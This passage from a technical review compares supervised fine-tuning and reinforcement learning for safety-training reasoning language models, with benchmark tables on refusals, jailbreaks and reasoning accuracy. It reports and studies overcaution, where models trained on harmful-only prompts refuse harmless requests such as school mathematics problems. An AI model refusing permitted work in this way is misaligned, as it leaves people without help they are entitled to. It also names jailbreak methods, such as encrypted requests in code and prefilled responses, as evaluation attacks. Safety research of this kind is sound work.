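RL has the best safety scores for both models. On AttaQ, it beats SFT on STAR-1 by 0.02 for one model and 0.03 for the other. On AIR-Bench, it leads by 0.07 for both.

Switching the SFT dataset from SafeChain to STAR-1 improved safety several times as much as switching from SFT on STAR-1 to RL. STAR-1 beat SafeChain by 0.39 on AttaQ and 0.34 on AIR-Bench for the distilled model, and by 0.29 and 0.22 for Qwen3-8B. Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much less safe than before. Jia and colleagues blame SafeChain's looser filtering. Another likely reason is that its traces came from a model that was not very safe itself, so imitating them weakened the safety training Qwen3-8B already had.

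The lead on AIR-Bench is nevertheless too large to be chance variation between prompts. Yu and colleagues criticise the benchmark for presenting refusal rates without confidence intervals, and Jia and colleagues give none either. With 5,694 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. The prompts are not fully independent, because Zeng and colleagues made many of them by rewriting another prompt in an uncommon dialect or adding an appeal to authority to it. Even if only a third of the prompts were independent, the margin would be about 2.2 points, still well below the 7-point gap.

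SFT might have scored higher on safety with a higher learning rate and more updates, though perhaps with some loss in reasoning ability. Wang and colleagues, who made STAR-1, used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 128. Jia and colleagues say they followed that recipe, but they used half the learning rate and batches of 256, which means about 20 updates instead of 40. Unlike the TARS study, this one tested each method at only one setting.

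### Reasoning accuracy

The next table shows accuracy in per cent, with the distilled 7-billion-parameter model (7B) beside Qwen3-8B (8B) for each benchmark.

| Training | GPQA Diamond: 7B | 8B | MATH-500: 7B | 8B | AIME 2024: 7B | 8B | AIME 2025: 7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.24 | 59.53 | 92.00 | 96.40 | 46.30 | 74.22 | 30.52 | 40.57 |
| SFT, R2D-R1 | 46.53 | 51.83 | 86.80 | 91.70 | 39.64 | 60.05 | 29.38 | 36.04 |
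| SFT, SafeChain | 48.48 | 57.01 | 91.05 | 95.00 | 42.60 | 67.60 | 28.64 | 39.06 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 47.54 | 59.79 | 91.80 | 95.50 | 46.88 | 74.69 | 31.87 | 42.55 |
| CPO | 47.85 | 53.54 | 90.75 | 95.55 | 41.67 | 68.33 | 27.86 | 42.29 |
| RL, STAR-1 prompts | 49.68 | 58.33 | 92.30 | 96.40 | 49.53 | 75.16 | 32.14 | 44.11 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT often reduces reasoning ability, which is true of SafeChain and R2D-R1 but hardly of STAR-1. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the distilled model scored 54.5% both before and after SFT on STAR-1, and 55.9% after RL. Qwen3-8B scored 67.7% before training, 68.1% after SFT on STAR-1 and 68.5% after RL. SFT on R2D-R1 lowered the distilled model's average by 3.9 points and Qwen3-8B's by 7.8, although the models trained on it for only one pass.

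Random variation is smaller here than in many of the earlier studies. Every AIME score in the table is consistent with averaging 64 answers to each of the 30 problems, which would give a standard error of at most 1.1 points. The distilled model's 3.2-point gain on AIME 2024 after RL is therefore probably more than sampling noise. However, RL's lead over SFT shrinks from 2.7 points on AIME 2024 to 0.3 on AIME 2025. The study also reports only one trained model for each method, so it cannot show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

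On GPQA Diamond, RL scored higher than SFT for the distilled model but lower for Qwen3-8B (58.33% against 59.79%, a difference of about three of the 198 questions). RL also left Qwen3-8B slightly below its original score, so the data do not support a general claim that RL improves reasoning.

The results do support the conclusion that neither method needs to damage reasoning. Jia and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to less forgetting, citing *RL's Razor*, a paper on why RL preserves more of a model's earlier abilities. But fine-tuning on STAR-1 caused little forgetting for RL to avoid.

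### Why STAR-1 did little for Granite

SFT on STAR-1 raised the distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but Granite's by only 0.02. Granite was safer than the distilled model before the training but less safe after it. Jia and colleagues suspect that STAR-1 suits models derived from DeepSeek-R1, because R1 generated the traces.

They tested this by measuring how predictable each model found the STAR-1 text before training. Their measure, Min-K% Prob, takes the $K\%$ of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and averages their negative log-likelihoods. With $K=60$ and five tokens that have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, only the last three count:

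$$-\frac{\log 0.5 + \log 0.2 + \log 0.1}{3} \approx 1.54$$

A lower number means the text is more familiar to the model, and the distilled model's numbers were consistently lower than Granite's. Jia and colleagues call this stronger memorisation, but DeepSeek released the distilled model before STAR-1 existed, so familiarity with R1's style is a better description.

Familiarity is a plausible cause of the difference, but comparing two models cannot establish it. Granite was also unfinished. Soule and Bergmann report in *IBM Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview* that it had been trained on 2.5 trillion of at least 15 trillion planned tokens, and that its training for reasoning was "very much incomplete". It uses only 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. A model with weak reasoning may gain little from traces that reason about a policy, whoever writes them.

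Granite's higher starting score also left it less room to improve. Qwen3-8B, which also started high, gained only 0.05 from the same data. But Granite still had considerable room, since it finished below the distilled model's score of 0.76.

RL raised Granite's AttaQ score by more than 0.05. This fits the idea that RL depends less on matching the data to the model, since the model learns from its own text. But RL's advantage over SFT is again only about 0.03, and the study reports no reasoning scores for Granite, so it is unclear whether RL weakened its reasoning.

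### Uncertainty at words such as "wait"

To explain the results, Jia and colleagues examined the distilled model's uncertainty at four turning-point words: "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". They measured the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$,

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j}\log_2 p_{t,j}$$

where $p_{t,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. An entropy of 0 means the model is certain of the next token. An entropy of 3 bits is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

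They collected passages containing these words from the original model's responses to AttaQ and AIME 2024. They then fed the same passages to the original, SFT and RL models, a procedure called teacher forcing, and averaged the entropies.

| Distilled Qwen 7B | AttaQ | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 bits | 3.12 bits |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.12 bits | 2.73 bits |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.09 bits | 3.00 bits |

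Jia and colleagues conclude that RL stops the model from exploring unsafe ideas but still lets it explore different solutions in mathematics. They argue that SFT restricts both kinds of exploration and so weakens reasoning.

The accuracy scores contradict the second part of this explanation. SFT lowered the entropy on AIME 2024 by 0.39 bits, equivalent to going from 8.7 equally likely tokens to 6.6, but accuracy on that test rose slightly, from 46.30% to 46.88%. The original model had the highest entropy and the lowest accuracy of the three, so entropy at these words does not predict how well the model solves the problems.

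On AttaQ, SFT lowered the entropy by 0.12 bits and RL lowered it by 0.15, so SFT accounts for most of the change. Low entropy does not mean a response is safe, because a model can assign high probability to a harmful continuation. The original model was the least safe of the three, yet its entropy on these prompts was only 0.24 bits, far below its entropy in mathematics.

Teacher forcing makes the comparison fair by giving all three models the same text, but the original model wrote that text. A model might never write these passages after safety training. A better test of the explanation would measure how often each model considers a harmful plan in its own traces and what it does next.

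### Refusals and helpful answers

RL's clearest advantage is on AIR-Bench, where only a refusal earns full marks. Zeng and colleagues give no credit for detailed help with a risky activity, even if the answer includes an ethical warning. They acknowledge that refusing in every category may not be ideal. Models refused less often in the category covering advice in regulated fields, such as medicine, finance and law, than in most others. A model could gain points there by refusing people whom a cautious answer would have helped.

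For Qwen3-8B, RL gave the highest refusal rates in nearly all of AIR-Bench's broad categories, while SFT gave lower rates than the untrained model in some, including defamation. RL may have taught the model a wider understanding of harm, or it may have made the model more cautious about everything. Jia and colleagues did not check for the latter by testing harmless requests that look harmful.

The second possibility is a serious one because all of STAR-1's prompts are harmful, so neither method had any examples in which refusal was the wrong response. Kim and colleagues had seen RL collapse into indiscriminate refusal under similar conditions. In an independent test, the distilled model refused over a third of XSTest's harmless prompts after SFT on STAR-1. Without XSTest scores for the RL model, it is unclear which method better balances refusing harmful prompts with answering harmless ones.

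AttaQ is less biased towards refusal. Kour and colleagues clip its reward model's raw scores to between −8 and 1, then rescale them to between 0 and 1. They caution that these reflect a broader quality than harmlessness, though on inspection the scores seemed to capture harmlessness well.

RL's lead of 0.02 for the distilled model corresponds to 0.18 on the raw scale. AttaQ's reward model and the one used in RL were both trained on public preference data, so a gap of this size could arise if both score certain phrasing higher. AIR-Bench avoids this problem because GPT-4o is the judge, but it is more biased towards refusal than AttaQ.

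Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their study did not include jailbreaks designed to defeat the models' defences. They also note that they tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters and that larger models may respond differently to training.

### The reward model as an extra source of information

Jia and colleagues used the same prompts for SFT and RL to isolate the effect of the training method, but the models also learned from other sources, which differed between the two methods. SFT used traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written under a policy and GPT-4o had filtered. RL used a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues had human annotators check some of these comparisons and guide the language models that labelled others.

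RL's small lead could therefore come from the reward model's signal about what makes a good response, from training on the reasoning model's own text, or from the RL algorithm. To separate these causes, a researcher could have the reasoning model write several responses to each STAR-1 prompt, pick the best with the Skywork reward model, and fine-tune the reasoning model on those. If that worked as well as RL, the lead would not depend on the RL algorithm.

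## January 2026: fine-tuning on traces the model writes itself

RL's small lead in the December comparison could have come from the reward or from training on the model's own text. Two methods from January 2026, ThinkSafe and STAR-S, help separate these explanations because they train on self-written text without RL. The model writes safety traces, a filter removes the bad ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model on the rest.

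### Distance from the original model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a reason why self-written text might matter. The researchers trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model, with different settings, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Some versions learned by SFT, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, and others by GRPO with a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, such as MMLU and HumanEval, to see what they had forgotten, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a substantial part of theirs.

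The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task $\tau$:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[\sum_z \pi_0(z\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(z\mid x)}{\pi(z\mid x)}\right]$$

The formula contains nothing about the old tasks. For safety training, a developer would measure drift on the safety prompts and expect it to predict the drop in mathematics performance. A curve based on drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment.

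Two policies can earn the same reward but drift by different amounts. Suppose a model complies with half of all harmful requests, and any refusal earns a reward of 1, whatever its style.

| | Original model | Nearby policy | Distant policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Refuses in its usual style | 45% | 88% | 10% |
| Refuses in an unfamiliar style | 5% | 10% | 88% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
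| Drift | 0 | 1.27 | 2.14 |

The original model writes nine refusals in its usual style for every one in the unfamiliar style. Training on its own outputs therefore mostly reinforces its usual style and leaves it close to the nearby policy, while SFT on traces from a teacher that writes in the unfamiliar style moves it close to the distant policy. The RealSafe-R1 paper had argued something similar about familiar text, and the same reasoning may explain why STAR-1 helped Granite so little.

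### Own text without penalties

RL also lowers the probability of bad outputs, which SFT does not do directly, and this could instead be why RL causes less forgetting. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods, including SimPO and 1–0 Reinforce. SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains the model on pairs of correct and incorrect responses. In 1–0 Reinforce, the model trains only on its own correct responses.

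| | Imitates correct responses only | Also penalises incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The results depended mainly on whose responses the model learned from, and the penalties made little difference.

In the image experiment, a small network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd image. Because many labelings were correct, the researchers could calculate the one closest to the network's original predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT can therefore preserve old abilities better than RL if it gets the right examples, but nobody can calculate the ideal examples for a language model.

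In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. In one version, each model wrote its responses once, before training, and SFT used only the correct ones. These models still forgot more than RL models that had learned about as much. Forgetting fell substantially when the model wrote new responses at the start of each pass through the data. GRPO mostly did as well without a KL penalty as with one, so the penalty does not explain RL's advantage either.

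A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in the models trained on fixed responses, but those models learned less of the new task. In a simulation where the policy was a single bell curve, imitating the target distribution caused slightly less forgetting than on-policy training. On-policy training caused less forgetting when the policy had two peaks, which Chen and colleagues consider more realistic for a language model.

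Neither study trained models to be safe. Chen and colleagues used safety benchmarks only to see whether other training eroded safety.

### ThinkSafe

*ThinkSafe* fine-tunes a model on safety traces the model writes itself, using prompts from SafeChain. It adds an instruction to each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. It adds nothing to harmless prompts. The model writes a trace and an answer for each prompt, and Llama Guard removes the unsafe responses. SFT then trains the model on the remaining responses without the added instruction. This is context distillation, as in deliberative alignment, but with two sentences in place of a safety specification.

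The instruction is necessary because the model writes too few good refusals without it. When the researchers left it out and used SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five responses to it were safe, Qwen3-8B became no safer. With the instruction, Llama Guard rejected fewer than 5% of the Qwen3 models' responses to harmful prompts and 13% of the smallest distilled model's.

Bluntly telling Qwen3-0.6B to refuse produced more effective training data than asking it to evaluate a prompt's risks or examine the user's intent.

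The resulting traces are very predictable to the model that wrote them. Perplexity measures this as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to choosing between two equally likely tokens. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own traces and 7.35 on STAR-1's.

### Results against teacher-written traces

The table gives the average rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, followed by average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. All figures are percentages.

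| Training | Qwen3-8B: harmful | Reasoning | Distilled Qwen 7B: harmful | Reasoning | Distilled Llama 8B: harmful | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 76.1 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 52.0 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain | 38.9 | 78.7 | 50.5 | 69.3 | 44.4 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 68.2 | 14.1 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 78.4 | 39.2 | 69.6 | 24.9 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe kept reasoning accuracy within about a point of the original, or improved it, for all seven models in the main experiment (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) and for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Training on teacher-written traces had less consistent effects, lowering the distilled Llama model's accuracy but not Qwen3-8B's.

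The safety comparison with STAR-1 is less convincing. In the ThinkSafe experiments, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 47.9% of StrongREJECT prompts after STAR-1 training. Wang and colleagues had measured 1.0% for the same model and dataset, also with Llama Guard as the judge. The ThinkSafe experiments all applied LoRA to only some of the weight matrices, which may have been too little training for STAR-1's 1,000 examples. ThinkSafe drew on about 40,000 prompts.

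SafeChain is a fairer comparison because it uses the same prompts, but its teacher was not instructed to refuse. To isolate the effect of which model wrote the traces, the researchers gave other models the same refusal instruction and used their traces. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points when it learned from the traces of the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.5 points when it learned from its own. The two models are almost the same size, so the loss cannot come from a teacher too advanced for its student.

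Training in the other direction gave a more mixed result. The distilled model's safety average, which is the mean of its three harmful-response rates and its refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts (lower is better), improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's traces and by 8.0 with the model's own. Reasoning accuracy fell with Qwen3's traces and rose with the model's own. A safer teacher could thus still improve this model's safety more than self-written traces did, since a model that writes its own examples can only imitate refusals it can already produce.

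### Results against online training

The ThinkSafe researchers also trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO. The reward combined Llama Guard's estimated probability that the response was safe with a check on its format. A third method, on-policy self-distillation, has no reward at all. The model being trained writes a response $y$ without any added instruction. A frozen copy of the original model sees the refusal instruction $I$ for harmful prompts, and training moves the model's prediction at each token towards the copy's:

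$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid I,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

This gives a correction at every token, as SFT does, but on text the model has just written, as in RL.

| Training of Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
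| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

ThinkSafe took about a seventh of GRPO's time, including the time to write the data, and produced a safer model. GRPO did slightly better on reasoning, by 1.7 points. This small difference agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that text written throughout training preserves more of a model's abilities than text written once beforehand. Adding a KL term, which keeps the model's token predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's, nearly eliminated ThinkSafe's disadvantage on reasoning.

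These results come from one very small model and one GRPO setup, so they do not show that filtered SFT is generally safer than RL. GRPO also had a harder task because it depended on the model refusing unprompted, while ThinkSafe and self-distillation both used the refusal instruction to produce or recognise good refusals. A warm start for GRPO would have made the comparison more even. The researchers suggest using ThinkSafe's data for this but did not try it.

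### STAR-S

ThinkSafe's model writes its data once. In STAR-S, the model writes new data in each round, with help from the training in the round before. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, used DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Qwen3-14B. The training prompts were 5,000 from WildJailbreak and 1,000 ordinary instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt with ten rules in view. Five are safety rules based on OpenAI's policies, and five are general rules about being informative and helpful.
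2. For many of the WildJailbreak prompts, the trace already begins with a passage from the original model's own reasoning, written without the rules. Such a passage often leads towards a harmful answer, so the model has to notice the mistake and change course.
3. If the model still fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and the reasoning so far may be wrong.
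4. A classifier, WildGuard, keeps only refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. SFT trains the original model on these, with the rules and hints removed and no loss on the flawed passages.

The fine-tuned model from each round generates the training data for the next. Every round of SFT starts from the original model, so errors in the parameters do not accumulate across rounds, although errors in the data still can. The main results come from the second round.

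The table gives the average percentage of safe responses over six sets of jailbreaks. The averages are recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages for Qwen3-14B do not match those scores.

| Training data | Distilled Qwen 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| STAR-1 | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| Own traces written with the rules, one round | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's traces written with the rules | 92.9 | 89.8 |
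| STAR-S | 93.6 | 95.8 |

The largest gains were on CodeChameleon, which hides an encrypted request in a programming task. One round of fine-tuning on plain self-written traces made the distilled model safe on 61% of these attacks, and STAR-S raised this to 90%. Average scores on four general benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, changed by at most half a point. But those benchmarks are fairly easy for models of this size, so a loss on harder problems could have gone unnoticed.

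Safety rose with each round, but the flawed passages and the hints also helped, so repetition explains only part of the advantage over a single round. Without the flawed passages and hints, traces from the stronger DeepSeek model made both students safer than their own traces did, by almost 12 points for the distilled model. In the ThinkSafe exchange, the distilled model also became safer with another model's traces. Wu and colleagues report no general benchmark scores for the students trained on DeepSeek's traces, so it is unclear whether the extra safety came with weaker general performance. They did not compare STAR-S with RL.

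### Filtering as a yes-or-no reward

Filtered self-training is closer to RL than it looks. Let $r(z)$ be 1 if output $z$ is safe and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the share of the model's outputs that are safe. RL without a KL penalty follows the gradient of the average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}[r(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big] = p\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\;\big|\;z\text{ safe}\big]$$

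The last expectation is the direction in which SFT on the safe outputs would move the model. For a single step on fresh outputs, the two methods therefore move the model in the same direction on each prompt and differ only in how far they move it.

Filtering also explains why on-policy training stays close to the original model. Discarding the unsafe outputs leaves the relative frequencies of the safe ones unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions containing only safe outputs, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the model. The divergence equals $-\log p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the model's outputs that are safe, so it is 0.69 if half are safe. It is taken in the opposite direction from their drift measure, but it predicted forgetting almost as well. Under idealised conditions, which neural networks do not fully meet, repeated filtering and training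 leads to the nearest policy that is always safe.

The equivalence no longer holds when the outputs come from an earlier version of the model. GRPO gives unsafe outputs a negative advantage, while filtered SFT discards them. This difference hardly matters on outputs from the current model, because raising the probability of safe outputs lowers that of unsafe ones, and subtracting the group's mean reward only makes the gradient less noisy. But with older outputs, as in any SFT on fixed examples, SFT does not correct new ways of complying with harmful requests that the model develops during training. STAR-S can catch such a failure only between rounds, and ThinkSafe cannot catch it at all.

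ThinkSafe also differs in adding instructions to steer the model. Even after filtering, the steered outputs are not quite what the model would have written by itself, so ThinkSafe trades some closeness to the original model for far more usable refusals.

### Separating the text from the reward

"SFT versus RL" therefore involves several choices, including who writes the training text, how often it is renewed and what judges it. The TARS study and Jia and colleagues' comparison changed several of these at once, so neither shows that the reward caused RL's lead. The ThinkSafe exchange suggests that much of the damage to reasoning comes from training on text written by another model, which a developer can avoid without RL.

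In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later compared training on ThinkSafe's fixed traces with self-distillation on fresh ones, using the same source of prompts and training all the parameters. Fresh traces gave a better balance of safety and reasoning in all five models, with the largest gains in the smallest. They argue that SFT spreads its corrections over the whole response, although whether the model complies is usually determined in the first few tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, the predictions of the model and its frozen copy differed most over the first ten tokens, especially at openings such as "Sure" and "Here".

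But part of their gain may come from a better instruction. Fu and colleagues tested 30 candidates and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe response into a safe one. In a separate test of instructions that did this for 9% to 78% of harmful prompts, those with higher rates produced safer models. *PolicyAlign* (2026) uses a written safety policy as the instruction, which makes the method similar to the first stage of deliberative alignment. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that, with fresh text, the frozen copy's corrections become unreliable once the model has begun an unsafe response, because the copy has to continue from that beginning.

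A clean test would train one reasoning model in four ways on the same prompts, with the same safety classifier throughout:

| Who writes the responses | When | How the classifier's verdict is used |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | once | SFT on safe responses |
| The model itself | once | SFT on safe responses |
| The model itself | at every step | SFT on safe responses |
| The model itself | at every step | GRPO with a yes-or-no reward |

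Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between adjacent rows would measure the effects of who wrote the responses, of generating new responses during training, and of how GRPO uses the reward. All four runs would need the same warm start. Shenfeld and colleagues did three of them on chemistry questions, leaving out the one with self-written responses fixed in advance. None of the safety studies described here did all four.

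## 2026: refusal of harmless requests under each method

Jia and colleagues found RL somewhat safer than SFT on the same prompts, but they did not measure how often either model refused harmless requests. Several studies from 2026 did. When the training prompts were all harmful, both methods usually made models refuse many harmless requests, and RL sometimes caused more of these refusals than SFT. Adding harmless prompts with similar wording made these refusals less common under both methods.

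### An independent test of STAR-1 and SafePath

In February 2026, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* compared DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions fine-tuned for safety. The original refused 1.6% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, the STAR-1 version refused 36.4%, and the SafePath version refused 41.2%. When a harmful request appeared word for word in the prompt, both fine-tuned versions responded safely every time, compared with 72% of the time for the original.

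The SafePath result is surprising because its training examples contain no refusals, only the opening "Let's think about safety first". But all the examples used harmful prompts, so the model may have learned to write this opening for any prompt that looks suspicious. Traces that begin this way probably end in a refusal more often.

Other researchers have measured lower rates for the same distilled model. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* reports 29.3% over-refusal after STAR-1 training, averaged over several runs. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 2.4% for STAR-1 and 0% for SafePath on XSTest. But a low over-refusal rate means little unless the model is also safe, and in this test the training did little for safety. The model gave harmful responses to 63.6% of StrongREJECT prompts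 before training, 47.9% after STAR-1 and 64.9% after SafePath. The STAR-1 figures match those from the ThinkSafe experiments, which trained only part of the model with LoRA.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Wu and colleagues found that the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 10.4% of harmless XSTest prompts before any safety training. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model refused none of a sample of 100. After STAR-1 training, Wu and colleagues measured 14.4%, an increase of only four points, so STAR-1 may raise refusals less in larger models.

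### Harmless words that trigger refusal

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. One such prompt asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as users of a product. Only the deception is harmful, but the model learns to refuse the whole prompt, including "can you help me" and "create a video", and may then refuse other requests that contain these phrases. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

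To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each training prompt. For example, a request for ways to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They kept the 248 rewritten prompts that GPT-4o would answer. GPT-4o also wrote three further versions of each, progressively less like the original.

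An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of the 248 prompts before safety training. After SFT with 80% of the weight on harmless examples, it refused 71.4% of them, but only 45.4% of the versions least similar to the harmful prompts. This drop supports the idea that refusal spreads to text that resembles the harmful prompts. After SFT on harmful prompts alone, the model refused all of the original 248 prompts and 96.4% of the least similar versions, so it was probably refusing almost everything, whatever the wording.

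Reasoning models can also refuse harmless requests after safety fine-tuning. In one example from *Reasoning Structure Matters*, a model trained on STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain the spread in terms of gradients. Suppose one small training step of size $\eta$ makes a refusal $y$ more likely for a harmful prompt $x$. To a first approximation, the change for another prompt $x'$ is

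$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x') \approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

If the gradients for $x$ and $x'$ point in similar directions, learning to refuse $x$ also makes the model more likely to refuse $x'$. Lu and colleagues compared 25 harmful prompts with 25 harmless ones that look harmful, and found that normalised gradient similarity between the two groups stayed high throughout SFT. The refusal rate on the harmless lookalikes rose above 20%, even though the training data had 20 ordinary instructions for every harmful prompt.

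The experiments used SFT, but the explanation should also apply to RL. A policy-gradient update uses the same gradients, weighted by each output's advantage. If RL reinforces refusals of harmful prompts and nothing counteracts this, the refusals should spread to similar harmless prompts.

### SFT, prefilled SFT and RL compared

Xue and colleagues then tested three kinds of safety training. The first was ordinary SFT on refusals. The second was prefilled SFT, which puts a few words of agreement before each refusal so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The third was RL with PPO and a verifiable reward, in which fixed rules check whether a response is harmful.

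The researchers ran each method with two sets of harmless data. The first contained about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection, and the second contained the 248 rewritten prompts, which match the wording of the harmful ones.

The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused on four benchmarks. Koala has everyday questions, GSM8K has school mathematics, and the harmless half of JailbreakBench and the hard part of OR-Bench have requests that only look harmful. The last column gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, averaged over three other benchmarks.

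| Model and training | Harmless data | Koala | GSM8K | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | – | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 57.2 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, SFT | matched | 21.1 | 1.0 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3, RL | Alpaca | 6.7 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 98.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3, RL | matched | 4.4 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 57.1 | 13.3 |
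| Llama 2, none | – | 7.8 | 0.2 | 56.0 | 4.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | Alpaca | 33.3 | 51.2 | 92.0 | 99.9 | 7.2 |
| Llama 2, prefilled SFT | matched | 12.2 | 1.0 | 39.0 | 55.3 | 12.0 |

With the Alpaca data, SFT made Llama 3 refuse nearly all the school mathematics problems, while RL barely affected its answers to ordinary requests. Under both methods, however, the model refused almost all of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Replacing the Alpaca data with the matched prompts lowered the OR-Bench refusal rate by about 41 points under each method. The choice of harmless data therefore mattered far more than the choice of method on OR-Bench, while both mattered on JailbreakBench.

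Prefilled SFT followed the same pattern, with the matched data roughly halving refusals on OR-Bench. Its safety figures cannot be compared with the others because Xue and colleagues tested the Llama 2 models with attacks that supply the start of the model's response.

The matched data also made the models somewhat less safe, especially under RL, where the share of harmful requests answered rose from 2.8% to 13.3%. The RL model may therefore refuse fewer requests partly because its safety training was weaker. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 with SFT on less closely matched prompts, it refused 54.6% to 60.3% of Koala's questions instead of 21.1%, but answered fewer harmful requests.

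All these rates come from a search for refusal phrases, which can misclassify individual responses. The models also do not write long traces, so the SFT results concern training on refusals rather than on traces that reason about safety.

### Shortcuts of wording and format

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models (DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models and Qwen3-4B) with SFT and GRPO. They found that both methods can teach a model to refuse because of superficial features, which they call shortcuts. One kind of shortcut is a word such as "exploit", and the other is the chat template, the markers that software places around each message to show who is speaking.

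They tested the template shortcut by deleting the template markers and leaving the user's words unchanged. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model defended against 99.0% of StrongREJECT attacks with the markers and 77.7% without them. After GRPO, the figures were 100% and 93.2%. Some of the model's refusals evidently depended on the markers.

To find the words that matter, Liu, Sun and colleagues mask one token of a harmful prompt at a time and measure how much this changes the probability of the refusal. If $A$ is the set of token positions in the refusal and $\tilde{x}^{(i)}$ is the prompt with its $i$-th token masked, the token's score is

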